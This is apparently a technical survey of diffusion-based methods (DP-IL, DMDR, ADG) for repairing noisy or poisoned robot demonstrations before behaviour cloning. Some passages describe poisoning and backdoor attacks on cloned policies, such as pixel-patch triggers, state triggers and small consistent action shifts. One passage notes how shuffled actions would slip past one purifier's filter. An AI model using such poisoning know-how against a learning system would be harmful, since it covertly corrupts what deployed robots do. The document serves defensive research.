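# Purifying corrupted demonstrations before behaviour cloning

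## Behaviour cloning and the ways its demonstrations can be corrupted

Behaviour cloning (BC) is the simplest form of imitation learning, which trains a controller from examples of an expert performing a task. The expert may be a person or an existing program. Each demonstration is a recorded sequence of states (positions, speeds, camera images) together with the action the expert took in each state. Supervised learning then uses many demonstrations to fit a policy, a function that takes a state and returns an action. Engineers use BC for driving, robot arms and walking machines, chiefly because it needs neither a reward function nor trial and error in the world.

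In behaviour cloning, the policy learns the errors in its demonstrations. Sensors drift, demonstrators make mistakes, and anyone who can write to the dataset can change what the robot later does. One remedy is purification, which alters corrupted demonstrations before training to bring them closer to clean ones, instead of deleting or down-weighting them. How much performance this recovers depends heavily on the kind of corruption, and papers use words such as "noisy" and "poisoned" for quite different things.

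### What training minimises, and how small errors grow

The fitting step needs a loss, a number that measures how far the policy's choices lie from the recorded ones. Pandian and Baheri (2025), in *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning*, use the negative log-likelihood:

L(θ) = − Σ log π_θ(a_t | s_t)

Here π_θ(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the policy, with parameters θ, assigns to the recorded action a_t in the recorded state s_t, and the sum runs over the steps of a demonstration. The loss falls as the recorded actions become more probable under the policy. For continuous actions, such as a steering angle or joint torque, many researchers instead use the squared error Σ ‖π_θ(s_t) − a_t‖², where π_θ(s_t) is the predicted action. If the policy outputs a bell curve of fixed width around its predicted action, the two losses differ only by a constant and a scale factor, so the same parameters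 minimise both.

Neither loss measures whether the recorded action was good. Under squared error, a very wrong label influences the policy more than a slightly wrong one, because the gradient grows with the distance between the label and the policy's prediction.

A small average loss on the recordings does not guarantee good driving either. The policy's own actions decide which states come next, and after one mistake it may face a state that no demonstration covers, where further mistakes are likely. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) give the classic bound on these compounding errors in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. If the policy picks a wrong action with probability ε in the states that the expert visits, and each step has a cost between 0 and 1, the policy's total cost over T steps can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. The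 chance that the first mistake falls on any particular step is at most ε, and a mistake at step t can add up to 1 unit of cost at each of the T − t + 1 steps from there to the end. Adding these up gives εT(T + 1)/2. With 100 steps and ε = 0.001, the total is about 5 units, within the bound of 10, whereas independent errors would add only 0.1. Ross and colleagues add that the bound is tight, in the sense that the extra cost does grow quadratically with T on some problems.

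*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that cloning with the log-likelihood loss can avoid any penalty for long episodes, provided that the total reward stays within a fixed range and the class of candidate policies contains the expert and is not too rich. For continuous actions, however, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proved that the error can grow exponentially with episode length, even if the expert is smooth and deterministic and the physical system damps out disturbances on its own. This result applies when the clone is also smooth and deterministic. It does not apply if the expert's data spread widely enough around the usual path, and more elaborate policies can also avoid the problem.

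Action chunking, where the policy commits to several actions at a time, is one such elaboration. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved that sufficiently long chunks prevent the exponential growth when the system is stable without feedback. Why chunking helps is still under discussion. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) reports that policies that choose a new action at every step, but based on an older state, do about as well.

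In this theory, corruption raises the error per step, which then multiplies over the episode, so a repair that removes half of the label error may restore far more or far less than half of the lost performance. Spread in the data protects the clone, so a repair that pulls every recording towards the expert's usual path could do some harm. The guarantee of Foster and colleagues compares the clone with the policy that produced the data, so even a perfect clone will perform badly if that policy did.

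### Who corrupts what, when and with what knowledge

The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning by the stage of the system's life cycle at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The same criteria can be used to classify accidental corruption, although the knowledge criterion mostly doesn't apply.

| Corruption | Who causes it | What changes | When | Knowledge used |
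|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor or actuator noise added to recordings | Nobody on purpose; faulty equipment | The recorded states or actions, while the real events stay the same | During logging or afterwards | None |
| Noisy expert | An expert with erratic control | The executed actions and, through them, the later states | During the performance | None about the learner |
| Unskilled expert | An expert who has not mastered the task | The whole course of the performance | During the performance | None about the learner |
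| Bounded adversarial edits | An attacker who can write to the dataset | States or actions, each by no more than a set amount | Between recording and training | The dataset, and often a model: the victim's own or a stand-in |
| Planted triggers | An attacker who can write to the dataset or tamper with the recording session | A cue in some of the states, which training ties to a harmful behaviour | Before training, and again in use, when the attacker presents the cue | The dataset, usually without the victim's model |

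The standard simulation of equipment noise comes from Chen, Yong and Sun (2025), in *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models*. They take finished expert recordings and, with probability p, add a random number to each state, and independently to each action. This changes the recordings but not what the expert did. Pandian and Baheri do something similar but call it poisoning. Their "action poisoning" adds Gaussian noise to the recorded actions of some trajectories, with a standard deviation of 0.8 times the typical action range, and their "state poisoning" adds much weaker Gaussian noise to the states. No attacker chooses these values, so results on them are evidence about random noise, not deliberate attacks.

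*Imitation Learning from Purified Demonstrations* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) uses both noisy and unskilled experts. For the noisy expert, the researchers took a well-trained program that controls a simulated walking robot and added Gaussian noise to its actions, with a standard deviation of 0.6, 0.4 or 0.25. The demonstrations' returns (total reward per episode) show that the robot executed the noisy actions, since adding noise to the files afterwards would not have affected how it walked. In Ant, a task with a four-legged robot, the original expert earned 4,349, while the demonstrations at the highest noise level earned −73.

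For the unskilled expert, Wang and colleagues saved copies of a program after 1, 1.5 and 3 million of its 5 million training steps. In HalfCheetah, a two-legged running task, those copies scored 1,491, 2,217 and 3,263, while the expert scored 4,624. Recordings of a half-trained program may contain no noise. The program makes the same mistake each time it is in the same state, so more data of the same kind only reinforces the mistake. Chen and colleagues state that their method does not cover this case.

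The last two rows of the table are poisoning in the strict sense, which is the deliberate corruption of training data to change what the trained policy does. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) distinguishes data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker alters a model's parameters directly. A data poisoner can influence only the data, not the learning algorithm. In a bounded edit, the attacker keeps each change small, usually so that the data still look normal, and chooses the direction of the change for its effect.

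A planted trigger creates a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen cue is present. In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) pasted a 3 × 3 pixel patch into driving-game images where the expert pressed the accelerator. They left the actions unchanged, so every label still matches what the expert did. Their attacker has full access to the dataset and can later query the trained policy's outputs, but cannot see inside the policy. *State Backdoor* (2026) instead uses the robot's starting position as the cue. Its assumed attacker is a maintenance technician who services and calibrates a robotic arm, knows nothing about the victim's model, and trains a surrogate model to help craft the poison.

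### Noise in the file and noise on the road

A one-dimensional steering problem shows the difference between added and executed noise. A car drives along a straight lane, and its state x is its offset from the centre line in metres. The action a shifts the car sideways, so the next state is x + a. The expert always removes half of the offset, so a = −0.5x. The car starts one metre off centre, and the only error is +0.4 on the first action. Each cell below gives the recorded state, then the recorded action.

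| Step | Clean recording | Error added to the file afterwards | Same error executed on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00, −0.50 | 1.00, −0.10 | 1.00, −0.10 |
| 2 | 0.50, −0.25 | 0.50, −0.25 | 0.90, −0.45 |
| 3 | 0.25, −0.125 | 0.25, −0.125 | 0.45, −0.225 |

If an action is corrupted after the demonstration is recorded, it no longer matches the next recorded position. For example, a car at 1.00 that moves by −0.10 should arrive at 0.90, but the file lists its next position as 0.50. If the car instead executes the wrong action during the demonstration, it does arrive at 0.90, and the expert then shows the right correction from there. The recording then has one bad label, followed by good examples of recovery from a position that is not in the clean recording.

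Errors in recorded states have a different effect. If the logger records 0.90 at step 2 when the car is at 0.50, the file pairs 0.90 with −0.25, which is the correction for 0.50. The demonstration then includes a state the car was never in.

Random errors in recorded actions largely cancel in a squared-error fit if they average to zero and there is enough data, so the clone still learns roughly a = −0.5x. Random errors in recorded states do not cancel. If the noise has the same variance as the true positions, the best straight-line fit has half the proper slope, a = −0.25x, and the clone steers back too weakly. After three steps from one metre out, it is still 42 centimetres off centre, where the expert would be at 12.5. Deliberate edits can do lasting damage with much smaller changes because they need not average to zero. If an attacker adds 0.05 to every recorded action, the clone learns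 a = −0.5x + 0.05 and settles 10 centimetres from the centre line, although each edit is an eighth of the random error in the table.

Executed noise can even be useful. *DART* (2017) deliberately injects noise while a supervisor demonstrates, to collect corrective examples around the supervisor's normal path. Zhang and colleagues analyse a version in which the system executes the noisy action but the file records the action the expert intended. In the steering example, the file would contain −0.50 at step 1 and 0.90 at step 2. They prove that such data limit compounding errors for smooth systems if the training set also includes some trajectories without noise. A purifier that corrected only a noisy expert's action labels, and left the real states unchanged, would therefore produce data close to what they recommend. A purifier that also changes the states may lose part of that benefit.

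The Ant demonstrations with a return of −73 show the limit of this optimism. Their states are all real, but most come from a robot failing to walk.

The example also shows a problem with the first row of the table of corruptions. Chen and colleagues motivate their noise partly by control errors such as motor jitter. But motor jitter moves the robot, so it would also change the later states, and a faithful simulation would have to execute the noise. They instead add noise to finished files, which fits a bad sensor or a bad log much better.

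### What the defender may have to work with

To repair a recording, a defender needs some idea of what clean recordings look like, and methods differ in where they get it. The strongest assumption is that the defender has a clean reference set, a small number of demonstrations they trust. Wang and colleagues assume the defender has a few demonstrations from the best available expert and a large suspect collection. Pandian and Baheri set aside 20 per cent of the expert trajectories as verified and use them only to judge the rest. They suggest that an engineer could collect such a set while commissioning a machine or running it under supervision.

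Chen and colleagues use no trusted set and instead assume that at least half of the data are clean. An outlier detector ranks the samples, and the method treats the more typical half as good. How demanding this assumption is depends on whether one counts individual states and actions, state-action pairs or whole demonstrations. In their simulation, noise corrupts states and actions independently, so at a noise level of 0.2 both halves of a pair are clean in 64 per cent of cases. At 0.4, only 36 per cent of pairs are clean, although most individual states and actions still are. Even at 0.2, a 30-step demonstration has less than one chance in half a million of being entirely clean. Pandian and Baheri instead corrupt a chosen fraction of trajectories and leave the rest clean, so "20 per cent" corruption describes very different datasets in the two papers.

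A defender with neither a reference set nor a clean majority will struggle to purify the demonstrations. If half of the recordings steer correctly and half steer wrongly in a consistent way, no statistic computed from the recordings alone can identify which half to keep. The defender needs outside information, such as the laws of motion (which would expose the contradictory file in the steering example) or a score for each episode. *ADG* (2025) addresses the related problem of offline reinforcement learning, where the log includes rewards as well as actions. It introduces a diffusion model that learns to distinguish corrupted samples from clean ones, but this still requires some difference between them in the data.

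Each of these assumptions is less likely to hold when the corruption comes from an attacker than when it comes from a faulty sensor. An attacker who can write to the main dataset may also have access to the reference set, and one who knows that the defender ranks samples by how typical they are can craft edits that look typical.

### Diffusion models

Most of the purifiers in this literature rest on a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to remove Gaussian noise in many small steps. Image generators made the technique famous. Here the object is a state, an action or a state-action pair, which is just a list of numbers. Call a clean example x_0. The forward process mixes it with noise:

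x_i = √(ᾱ_i) · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_i) · ε

Here ε is a draw of standard Gaussian noise, not an error rate as before. The index i counts diffusion steps, not the time steps of the demonstration. As i increases, ᾱ_i falls from near 1 towards 0, so x_i goes from almost the original to almost pure noise. In the 1,000-step schedule of Wang and colleagues, the original has a weight of 0.999 at step 10 and the noise has a weight of about 0.04. At step 100 the weights are about 0.95 and 0.32, and by step 1,000 the original's weight is below 0.01.

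Training consists of a guessing exercise. The computer picks a clean example, a random step i and a random ε, computes x_i, and asks a neural network ε_φ to predict the noise from x_i and i alone. The loss is the squared error of that guess:

‖ε − ε_φ(x_i, i)‖²

Predicting the noise is as good as predicting the original, since the forward formula can be solved for x_0. If x_0 = 1 and ε = 0.5 at step 100, the mixture is 0.947 × 1 + 0.321 × 0.5, or about 1.108. If the noise is known, subtracting 0.321 × 0.5 and dividing by 0.947 gives back the original value of 1.

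The network cannot determine the noise exactly, because many combinations of original and noise produce the same mixture. It learns to predict the average noise over those combinations, which depends on which originals are common in its training data. Denoising therefore moves a point towards regions where clean examples are dense, and purifiers use this effect. The defender adds noise to a suspect recording up to some step, called the purification strength, and then uses the model to remove the noise.

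In the steering example, the clean pairs lie on the line a = −0.5x, and the bad label at step 1 put the pair (1.00, −0.10) off that line. A model that treats state and action as one object would move the pair roughly to the nearest point on the line, which is (0.84, −0.42). This changes the state as well as the action, so the new pair gives a correct steering action for a position the car was never in.

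### How to score a recovery

Two measures of success recur in what follows. The share of the expert's return is the return of the policy trained on purified data, divided by the expert's return. Gap closed asks how much of the damage the repair undid:

gap closed = (purified − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is the performance of a policy trained on that version of the data, as a return or a success rate.

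In an invented example, the expert's return is 5,000. A clone trained on clean recordings gets 4,500, one trained on corrupted recordings gets 1,500, and one trained on purified recordings gets 3,000. The clone trained on purified recordings therefore achieves 3,000/5,000, or 60 per cent, of the expert's return. Purification closes (3,000 − 1,500)/(4,500 − 1,500), or 50 per cent, of the gap between the clones trained on corrupted and clean recordings.

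The two measures can differ widely. If the clone of the corrupted data had already earned 2,800, the share would still be 60 per cent, but purification would have closed only 200/1,700 of the gap, about 12 per cent. The share also depends on where the reward scale puts zero. Adding a bonus of 1,000 per episode for every policy would raise the share from 60 to 67 per cent without changing how any policy behaves, while the gap closed would stay at 50 per cent. However, the gap closed is unstable when corruption did little damage, because its denominator is then close to zero.

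Calculating gap closed also requires cloning from clean versions of the same recordings, which not every study does. For their four simulated tasks, Wang and colleagues report the expert's return (4,349 in Ant, 4,624 in HalfCheetah, 4,963 in Walker2d and 3,594 in Hopper) and the score of a clone trained on the small trusted set alone. Neither can replace the score of a clone trained on the full dataset without its corruption, so only the share of the expert's return can be calculated from their main results.

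Both measures fail against backdoors because a policy with a backdoor is built to perform normally until the trigger appears. Kalra and colleagues found rewards close to the clean baseline in policies that obeyed the trigger almost every time. Even with a useless purifier, such a policy would earn a high share of the expert's return, and the gap closed would be one small number divided by another. A test of the defence therefore has to present the trigger and count how often it works, before and after purification. Kalra and colleagues call this the backdoor control rate, the proportion of triggered inputs on which the policy takes the attacker's chosen action.

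A successful defence would bring that rate down to about 31 per cent, the unpoisoned baseline in the driving game, rather than to zero, because accelerating is often the right thing to do. The attack in *State Backdoor* is untargeted, meaning the attacker has no particular action in mind, so the natural measure is how often the robot fails its task with the trigger present compared with how often it fails without it.

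## How demonstrations are purified before training

Three methods use a diffusion model to repair demonstrations. Each produces an ordinary dataset, so the cloning step does not change. They differ mainly in where they get their examples of clean data. Wang and colleagues' DP-IL (Diffusion Purified Imitation Learning) learns from a small trusted set. Chen and colleagues' DMDR (Diffusion-Model-Based Demonstration Restoration) and ADG (Ambient Diffusion-Guided Dataset Recovery) first have to find clean data inside the corrupted set. ADG was designed for offline reinforcement learning and repairs each time step using the steps around it.

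### An idea from image classification

Adding noise to a suspect input and then denoising it is a method from work on adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, proposed DiffPure, a defence that cleans each image just before the classifier processes it. The alteration is usually a faint pattern spread over many pixels. Gaussian noise obscures this pattern well before it hides the large shapes in the image, and a diffusion model trained on clean images then removes the noise and fills in plausible detail.

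The defender must choose how much noise to add. Too little leaves the attacker's pattern in place, while too much destroys the content, so the model produces a clean picture of something else. Nie and colleagues measure noise on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (pure noise). They show good reconstructions at 0.3 for photographs of faces in which an attacker had changed each pixel by up to 16 of 255 brightness levels. The defender does not need to know how the attack works, and the classifier needs no retraining.

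Robot demonstrations are in some ways harder to purify than images. A photograph has thousands of pixels that largely repeat each other's information, so a face is still recognisable under heavy noise. A state-action pair for a simple walking robot may have only 14 numbers, each of which matters. DiffPure also uses a model trained on a large image collection, whereas a robotics engineer may have only a handful of trusted demonstrations. The disturbances in DiffPure's tests are small by design, while an erratic demonstrator can make large errors.

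Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence and calculates how each pixel affects the outcome after passing through the whole purifier. Wang and colleagues applied the method to demonstrations but tested it on noisy and unskilled experts, with no attacker.

### DP-IL: repair with a trusted set

DP-IL relies on a trusted set and also assumes that a doubtful pair is a good pair plus some disturbance. This is reasonable for an expert with noisy control, but less so for a half-trained program, whose consistent mistakes are not disturbed versions of good pairs.

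The procedure has five steps:

1. Join each state and its action into one list of numbers, x. In the four-legged Ant task, this list has 111 numbers for the state and 8 for the action.
2. Train a diffusion model on the trusted pairs alone.
3. Take a suspect pair and add noise up to diffusion step i_r, the purification strength. The forward formula gives the result in a single calculation.
4. Denoise the pair one step at a time, from i_r down to 0.
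5. Train the policy on the trusted pairs and the purified pairs together.

The fourth step uses the standard reverse formula, which Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, derived for image generation:

x_{i−1} = (1/√α_i) · ( x_i − (β_i/√(1 − ᾱ_i)) · ε_φ(x_i, i) ) + √β_i · z

Here β_i is the variance of the noise that the forward process adds at step i, α_i is 1 − β_i, and ᾱ_i is the product of all the α values up to step i. The bracket subtracts a small fraction of the noise that the network ε_φ predicts. Dividing by √α_i reverses the slight shrinking that the forward process applies at each step. The last term adds a little Gaussian noise z, except at the final step. Without this term, the results would bunch together more tightly than real clean data do.

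When the setting i_r is 0, the procedure returns the suspect pair unchanged. At its maximum, almost nothing of the pair remains, and the model generates a new one from scratch. Wang and colleagues point out that a model trained on a few demonstrations would then generate data with little variety, so the policy would do hardly better than one trained on the trusted set alone.

### How much noise a given step adds

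The amount of noise at a given step depends on the schedule. In the 1,000-step schedule of Wang and colleagues, β rises linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02. The noise at step i has variance 1 − ᾱ_i, which for early steps is close to the sum of the β values so far. The first ten β values add up to 0.0019, whose square root is the noise weight of about 0.04 given in the previous section. The variance is 0.029 at step 50 (standard deviation 0.17) and 0.103 at step 100 (standard deviation 0.32).

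These figures are in the units of the data. Ho and colleagues chose the same schedule for images with pixel values rescaled to between −1 and 1, so a standard deviation of 0.04 is about 2 per cent of the full range. Robot data have no such natural range. Noise of 0.04 would hide the signal in a joint angle that varies by only 0.02 during the task, but would hardly affect a speed that varies by 10. Wang and colleagues don't mention rescaling when they describe their implementation. Anyone who applies the method to a new robot should therefore rescale the data first, or at least not expect the published step numbers to work unchanged.

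Wang and colleagues recommend gentle purification by default, with an i_r of 5 to 10 (noise of about 0.03 to 0.04) for simple tasks and 10 to 50 for difficult ones such as Ant. DiffPure, by comparison, uses 0.3, which is almost a third of the way along its scale. To find the best setting for each dataset, Wang and colleagues trained policies at several strengths and compared their performance. This is easy in a simulator, but on a real machine it means running several policies of unknown quality, including some that learned from badly purified data.

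### One bad action at three strengths

The bad label in the steering example pairs an offset of 1.00 with an action of −0.10 instead of −0.50. Suppose the trusted pairs cluster around the correct line a = −0.5x. They spread along the line with a standard deviation of 1. They also scatter across it with a standard deviation of w = 0.1, because even a good expert is not perfectly consistent. Suppose also that the network has learned this pattern perfectly.

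At a strength of 50, the forward process multiplies both numbers by 0.985, which gives (0.985, −0.099), and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.17 to each. Fifty reverse steps follow. Each one moves the pair only slightly, typically by less than a centimetre in the direction of the line. For bell-shaped data like these, the reverse formula leads to a simple result for the average outcome:

share of the error that remains = w² / (w² + (1 − ᾱ)/ᾱ)

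The fraction (1 − ᾱ)/ᾱ is the variance of the added noise relative to the remaining signal. At step 50 it is about 0.030, so a quarter of the error remains (0.010/0.040). The table gives the result for three strengths. The fourth column shows how far the average purified action is from the correct action for the new position, and the last column shows the standard deviation of the random change in position.

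| Strength | Noise added | Average pair afterwards | Remaining action error | Random change in position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no purification) | 0 | 1.00, −0.10 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.97, −0.15 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| 50 | 0.17 | 0.86, −0.33 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.77, −0.35 | 0.03 | 0.40 |

A strength of 10 hardly helps here, because the added noise is smaller than the expert's own scatter. A strength of 100 removes nearly all of the error, but it also typically moves the car 40 centimetres. The move is harmless in this simple problem because the new pair still shows a correct action for its new position. But a real robot may have 111 state numbers that must be consistent with each other, and an imperfect network could easily return a posture that the robot can't take up.

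The formula also suggests why gentle settings can work. If the trusted expert is very consistent, with w = 0.01, a strength of 10 already removes about 95 per cent of the error, though only with a perfect network. At step 10 the network trains on pairs about 0.04 from the line, but the bad pair lies 0.36 away, so the network has to extrapolate. Stronger noise brings the bad pair within the range of examples the network has learned from.

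DP-IL passes every suspect pair through this process, including good ones. Chen and colleagues criticise this because restoring an entire dataset can damage clean demonstrations. The process also changes states that were never wrong, such as those in the noisy experts' recordings. In Ant, 111 of the 119 numbers that DP-IL perturbs belong to the state.

The purifier also processes each pair separately, so it cannot check an action against the next position, and the purified pairs no longer form a physically possible sequence. This does not matter for behaviour cloning as described so far, which fits one pair at a time, but a policy that outputs several actions at once learns from sequences.

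Demonstrations can also be purified without a diffusion model. Wang and colleagues replaced it with mean, median and Gaussian smoothing filters. With the two noisiest Ant experts, cloning from the filtered data beat cloning from the raw recordings, though by less than DP-IL did.

### DMDR: find the clean half first

DMDR works in two stages, first sorting the data and then repairing whatever it has flagged. Both stages handle states and actions separately, because Chen and colleagues assume that different sensors record them and that noise therefore affects them independently.

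Sorting begins with two autoencoders, neural networks that learn to reproduce their input, one for states and one for actions. An autoencoder usually has a narrow middle layer that forces it to compress the data, and it reproduces unusual inputs badly, so a large error can indicate corruption. Chen and colleagues decided against using this error alone because essential parts of a demonstration can also be unusual. When a robot arm picks up an object, for example, most of the recording shows the arm travelling, so the brief moment of grasping looks unusual even though the task depends on it.

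DMDR instead applies the local outlier factor to the values in the middle layer. This standard method compares how crowded the data are around a sample with how crowded they are around its nearest neighbours. If a sample lies 0.5 from its neighbours, and those neighbours lie 0.1 from each other, its score is roughly 5. A sample inside an evenly spaced cluster scores about 1, even if the cluster is small and far from everything else. Grasping actions can therefore pass if they resemble one another and there are enough of them. DMDR uses 50 neighbours in most tasks, so a group of 20 similar grasps would still be compared with unrelated movements.

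The middle layer has 32 units in every task. In the pick-up task, a state has 16 numbers and an action has 4, so the network expands its input rather than compressing it. The autoencoder must then be useful for a reason other than compression, perhaps because it rearranges the data in a way that suits the outlier test.

DMDR labels the lowest-scoring half of the states as clean and the other half as noisy, and does the same for actions. This sorts the state-action pairs into four groups. For the pick-up task, which has 10,000 pairs, Chen and colleagues report the number of discarded pairs. The other counts follow from the rule that half of the states and half of the actions are labelled clean.

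| | Action labelled clean | Action labelled noisy |
|---|---|---|
| **State labelled clean** | 2,638 pairs, used to train the repair models | 2,362 pairs, action goes to repair |
| **State labelled noisy** | 2,362 pairs, state goes to repair | 2,638 pairs, discarded |

The repair stage trains two diffusion models on the 2,638 pairs that passed both checks. One learns to denoise a state given its action, and the other to denoise an action given its state. If the steering log wrongly lists an offset of 0.90 next to an action of −0.25, the state model can use the action to move the offset back towards 0.50. This works well because each action in the steering task corresponds to exactly one offset. In the pick-up task, the 4 numbers in an action cannot determine the 16 in a state, so the model has to get most of its information from the noisy state.

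For this reason, DMDR estimates how noisy each item is before repairing it. Two further networks learn to do this from clean pairs. In training, one item in a pair is noised to a known step between 0 and 100, and the network predicts that step from the noisy item and its clean partner. DMDR then leaves a flagged item from the real dataset unchanged if its estimated step is below 20. Otherwise, the diffusion model denoises the item from that step. Unlike DP-IL, DMDR does not add noise first. It treats the corruption as if a diffusion process had produced it, which suits the random noise in its main simulations.

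The threshold of 20 matters because the sorting stage flags many clean items. At a noise level of 0.2, random noise has corrupted about 2,000 of the 10,000 states, but the 50 per cent rule flags 5,000, so at least 3,000 of those are clean. The threshold means that DMDR can keep a clean item that was flagged, but only if its partner passed. DMDR discards pairs with two flags. In the pick-up task it discards 2,638 pairs, although noise has corrupted both halves of only about 400, and the rest contain at least one good value. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the waste and suggest recycling these pairs in future work. They also tried other cut-offs for the sorting stage in this task and found that 50 per cent worked best.

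A more serious weakness is that the filter sorts states and actions separately, so it cannot detect a normal state paired with a normal but wrong action. The bad label in the steering example would probably pass, because an offset of 1.00 is ordinary and so is an action of −0.10, which is the correct action at an offset of 0.20. An attacker could exploit this by shuffling the recorded actions among the time steps. Every state and action would still be a recorded value, so the outlier scores would not change, and the repair models would be trained on mismatched pairs. Random noise is much easier to catch, at least in states with many numbers, because it tends to produce combinations of joint angles and speeds that never occur in clean recordings.

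### ADG: hide the corruption, then look for it

Mismatched pairs are easier to detect in a sequence, because the car's next position can show that the steering label is wrong. *ADG* can use this evidence because it works on windows of 11 consecutive time steps, with the suspect step in the middle. Depending on the kind of corruption, each step in the window contains either the state alone or the state, action and reward. A state-only window can reveal a jump in position, but it does not include the steering action.

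The method must learn what normal windows look like from data that include bad ones. An ordinary diffusion model does this poorly. *ADG* trained one as a detector on partly corrupted data, and it worked for a while but then began to fit the corrupted samples too and missed more of them.

Their solution extends the work of Daras, Dimakis and Daskalakis, who showed in *Consistent Diffusion Meets Tweedie* (2024) how to train a diffusion model when every example is noisy. Suppose that each recording already contains Gaussian noise with a known standard deviation σ_n. The computer adds more noise until the total reaches σ_t, and the network learns to estimate the original noisy recording x_n from the noisier version x_t. The best estimate of the recording is a weighted average:

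E[x_n | x_t] = ((σ_t² − σ_n²)/σ_t²) · E[x_0 | x_t] + (σ_n²/σ_t²) · x_t

E[x_0 | x_t] is the best estimate of the unobserved clean value x_0, given the noisier value x_t. The network's estimate of the recorded value is a weighted average of this clean estimate and x_t. If the recording has noise level σ_n = 1 and the noisier value has σ_t = 2, the weights are 3/4 and 1/4. If x_t is 4 and the network's estimate of the recorded value is 2.5, the clean estimate must be 2, because 3/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 = 2.5. The network can learn to predict clean data from noisy examples this way, but only for noise levels above the one already in the data.

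In a partly corrupted dataset, the noise differs from sample to sample and nobody knows where it is. *ADG* therefore adds noise to every sample, up to step 30 of 100, and trains its first model only above that step. The added noise hides the difference between clean and corrupted samples. If the corruption has a standard deviation of 0.3 and the added noise has a variance of only 0.0019, as at step 10 of the DP-IL schedule, a corrupted sample has about 48 times as much noise variance as a clean one. At a later step, where signal and noise have equal weight, the noise variances are 0.545 and 0.5, a difference of 9 per cent. Step 30 is a compromise, since more noise hides the corruption better but also hides more of the real data. A proof in the paper covers Gaussian corruption of limited size and assumes that training can tolerate the small remaining difference.

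*Ambient Diffusion Policy* (2026), a newer method for robots, uses a related idea but does not repair the demonstrations. It trains on poor demonstrations only at certain noise levels, so the policy can learn from their useful parts while avoiding the harmful ones. This removes the need for a separate purification stage, but the policy must be a diffusion model, whereas a purified dataset can train any kind of policy.

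The first model in *ADG* then serves as a detector. It takes a window from the dataset, with no noise added, and predicts the noise in it as if the window were at step 30. The prediction should be near zero for a clean time step. The method sums the squares of the predicted noise values for the middle time step, rescales these scores to run from 0 to 1 across the dataset, and flags every time step with a score above 0.20.

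If the rescaling is linear, a few extreme values could make this rule miss moderate errors. A time step with ten times as much predicted noise as another has a score 100 times as high, so one enormous error would push the scores of errors a tenth its size down to about 0.01, far below the threshold. The extreme value could come from a sensor spike or an attacker. An engineer could guard against this by removing absurd values before running the detector.

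A second diffusion model makes the repairs. It trains at all noise levels on windows whose middle step passed the test, and its loss ignores any flagged steps elsewhere in the window. This masking is important because few windows are entirely clean. In the main tests, noise affected 30 per cent of time steps, so only about 3 per cent of steps had ten clean neighbours. To repair each flagged step, the method denoises the window centred on it, starting from diffusion step 30, and copies only the middle value back into the dataset. It discards no time steps.

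Using one network for both jobs worked less well, probably because the two training goals interfere with each other. Windows of 7 steps or more worked better than very short ones. The whole process took about 47 minutes on one graphics processor for a dataset of roughly 300,000 time steps, less time than any of the learning algorithms in the same comparison took to train.

Relying on neighbours can cause mistakes when real motion is abrupt. A robot's speed changes sharply when its foot hits the ground or its gripper meets an object, and a correct recording of this may look like an error. *ADG* lists discontinuous dynamics among its limitations. Its experiments train offline reinforcement learning algorithms rather than behaviour cloning, although the repaired states and actions could serve as demonstrations without the rewards.

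### What each method needs and discards

The methods differ most clearly when the error is consistent, as when the attacker adds 0.05 to every recorded steering action. DMDR and *ADG* have no unshifted actions to compare these with, because the shifted actions are the normal ones in the data they learn from. DP-IL can correct part of the shift if the attacker has not touched the trusted set. With the scatter assumed earlier, a strength of 50 would reduce the average shift to about 0.013, while a strength of 10 would reduce it only to about 0.042.

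| | DP-IL (Wang and colleagues) | DMDR (Chen and colleagues) | *ADG* |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Source of clean examples** | A small trusted set | The more typical half of the states and of the actions | Time steps that the detector does not flag |
| **Main assumption** | A suspect pair is a good pair plus a disturbance | Most data are clean, and corrupted states or actions look unusual on their own | Corruption stands out within its window, and added noise can hide it during training |
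| **Unit repaired** | A whole state-action pair | The state or the action of a pair, using the other as a guide | The middle step of an 11-step window |
| **Where denoising starts** | A step that the defender chooses for the dataset | A step that a network estimates for each item | Step 30 of 100 |
| **What is thrown away** | No pairs, but purified versions replace all suspect originals | Pairs with both state and action flagged, 26 per cent in the pick-up task | Nothing |

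## Simulation experiments with added noise

In simulation, Wang and colleagues tested DP-IL on demonstrations from noisy and half-trained experts, and Chen and colleagues tested DMDR on finished recordings with added noise. Neither study trained a clone on clean recordings, whose performance would be the ceiling for calculating gap closed. The DP-IL paper gives the expert's return instead, while the DMDR paper and its supplement give neither figure.

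### DP-IL with noisy experts

The four DP-IL tasks run in the MuJoCo physics simulator. They are Ant, HalfCheetah, the two-legged Walker2d and the one-legged Hopper. Motor commands in these tasks lie between −1 and 1, so action noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 is severe and 0.25 is moderate. Wang and colleagues trained every policy with five random seeds and scored it by its average return over 10 episodes. In the table below, plain BC learns from the trusted and noisy demonstrations together, and purified BC learns from the same data after DP-IL has processed the noisy part.

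The last column approximates gap closed by using the expert's return, because the clean clone's return is missing. A clean clone would probably score somewhat below the expert, in which case the true percentages would be larger.

| Task (expert's return) | Noise | Demonstrations' average | Plain BC | Purified BC | Share of expert's return | Distance to expert closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
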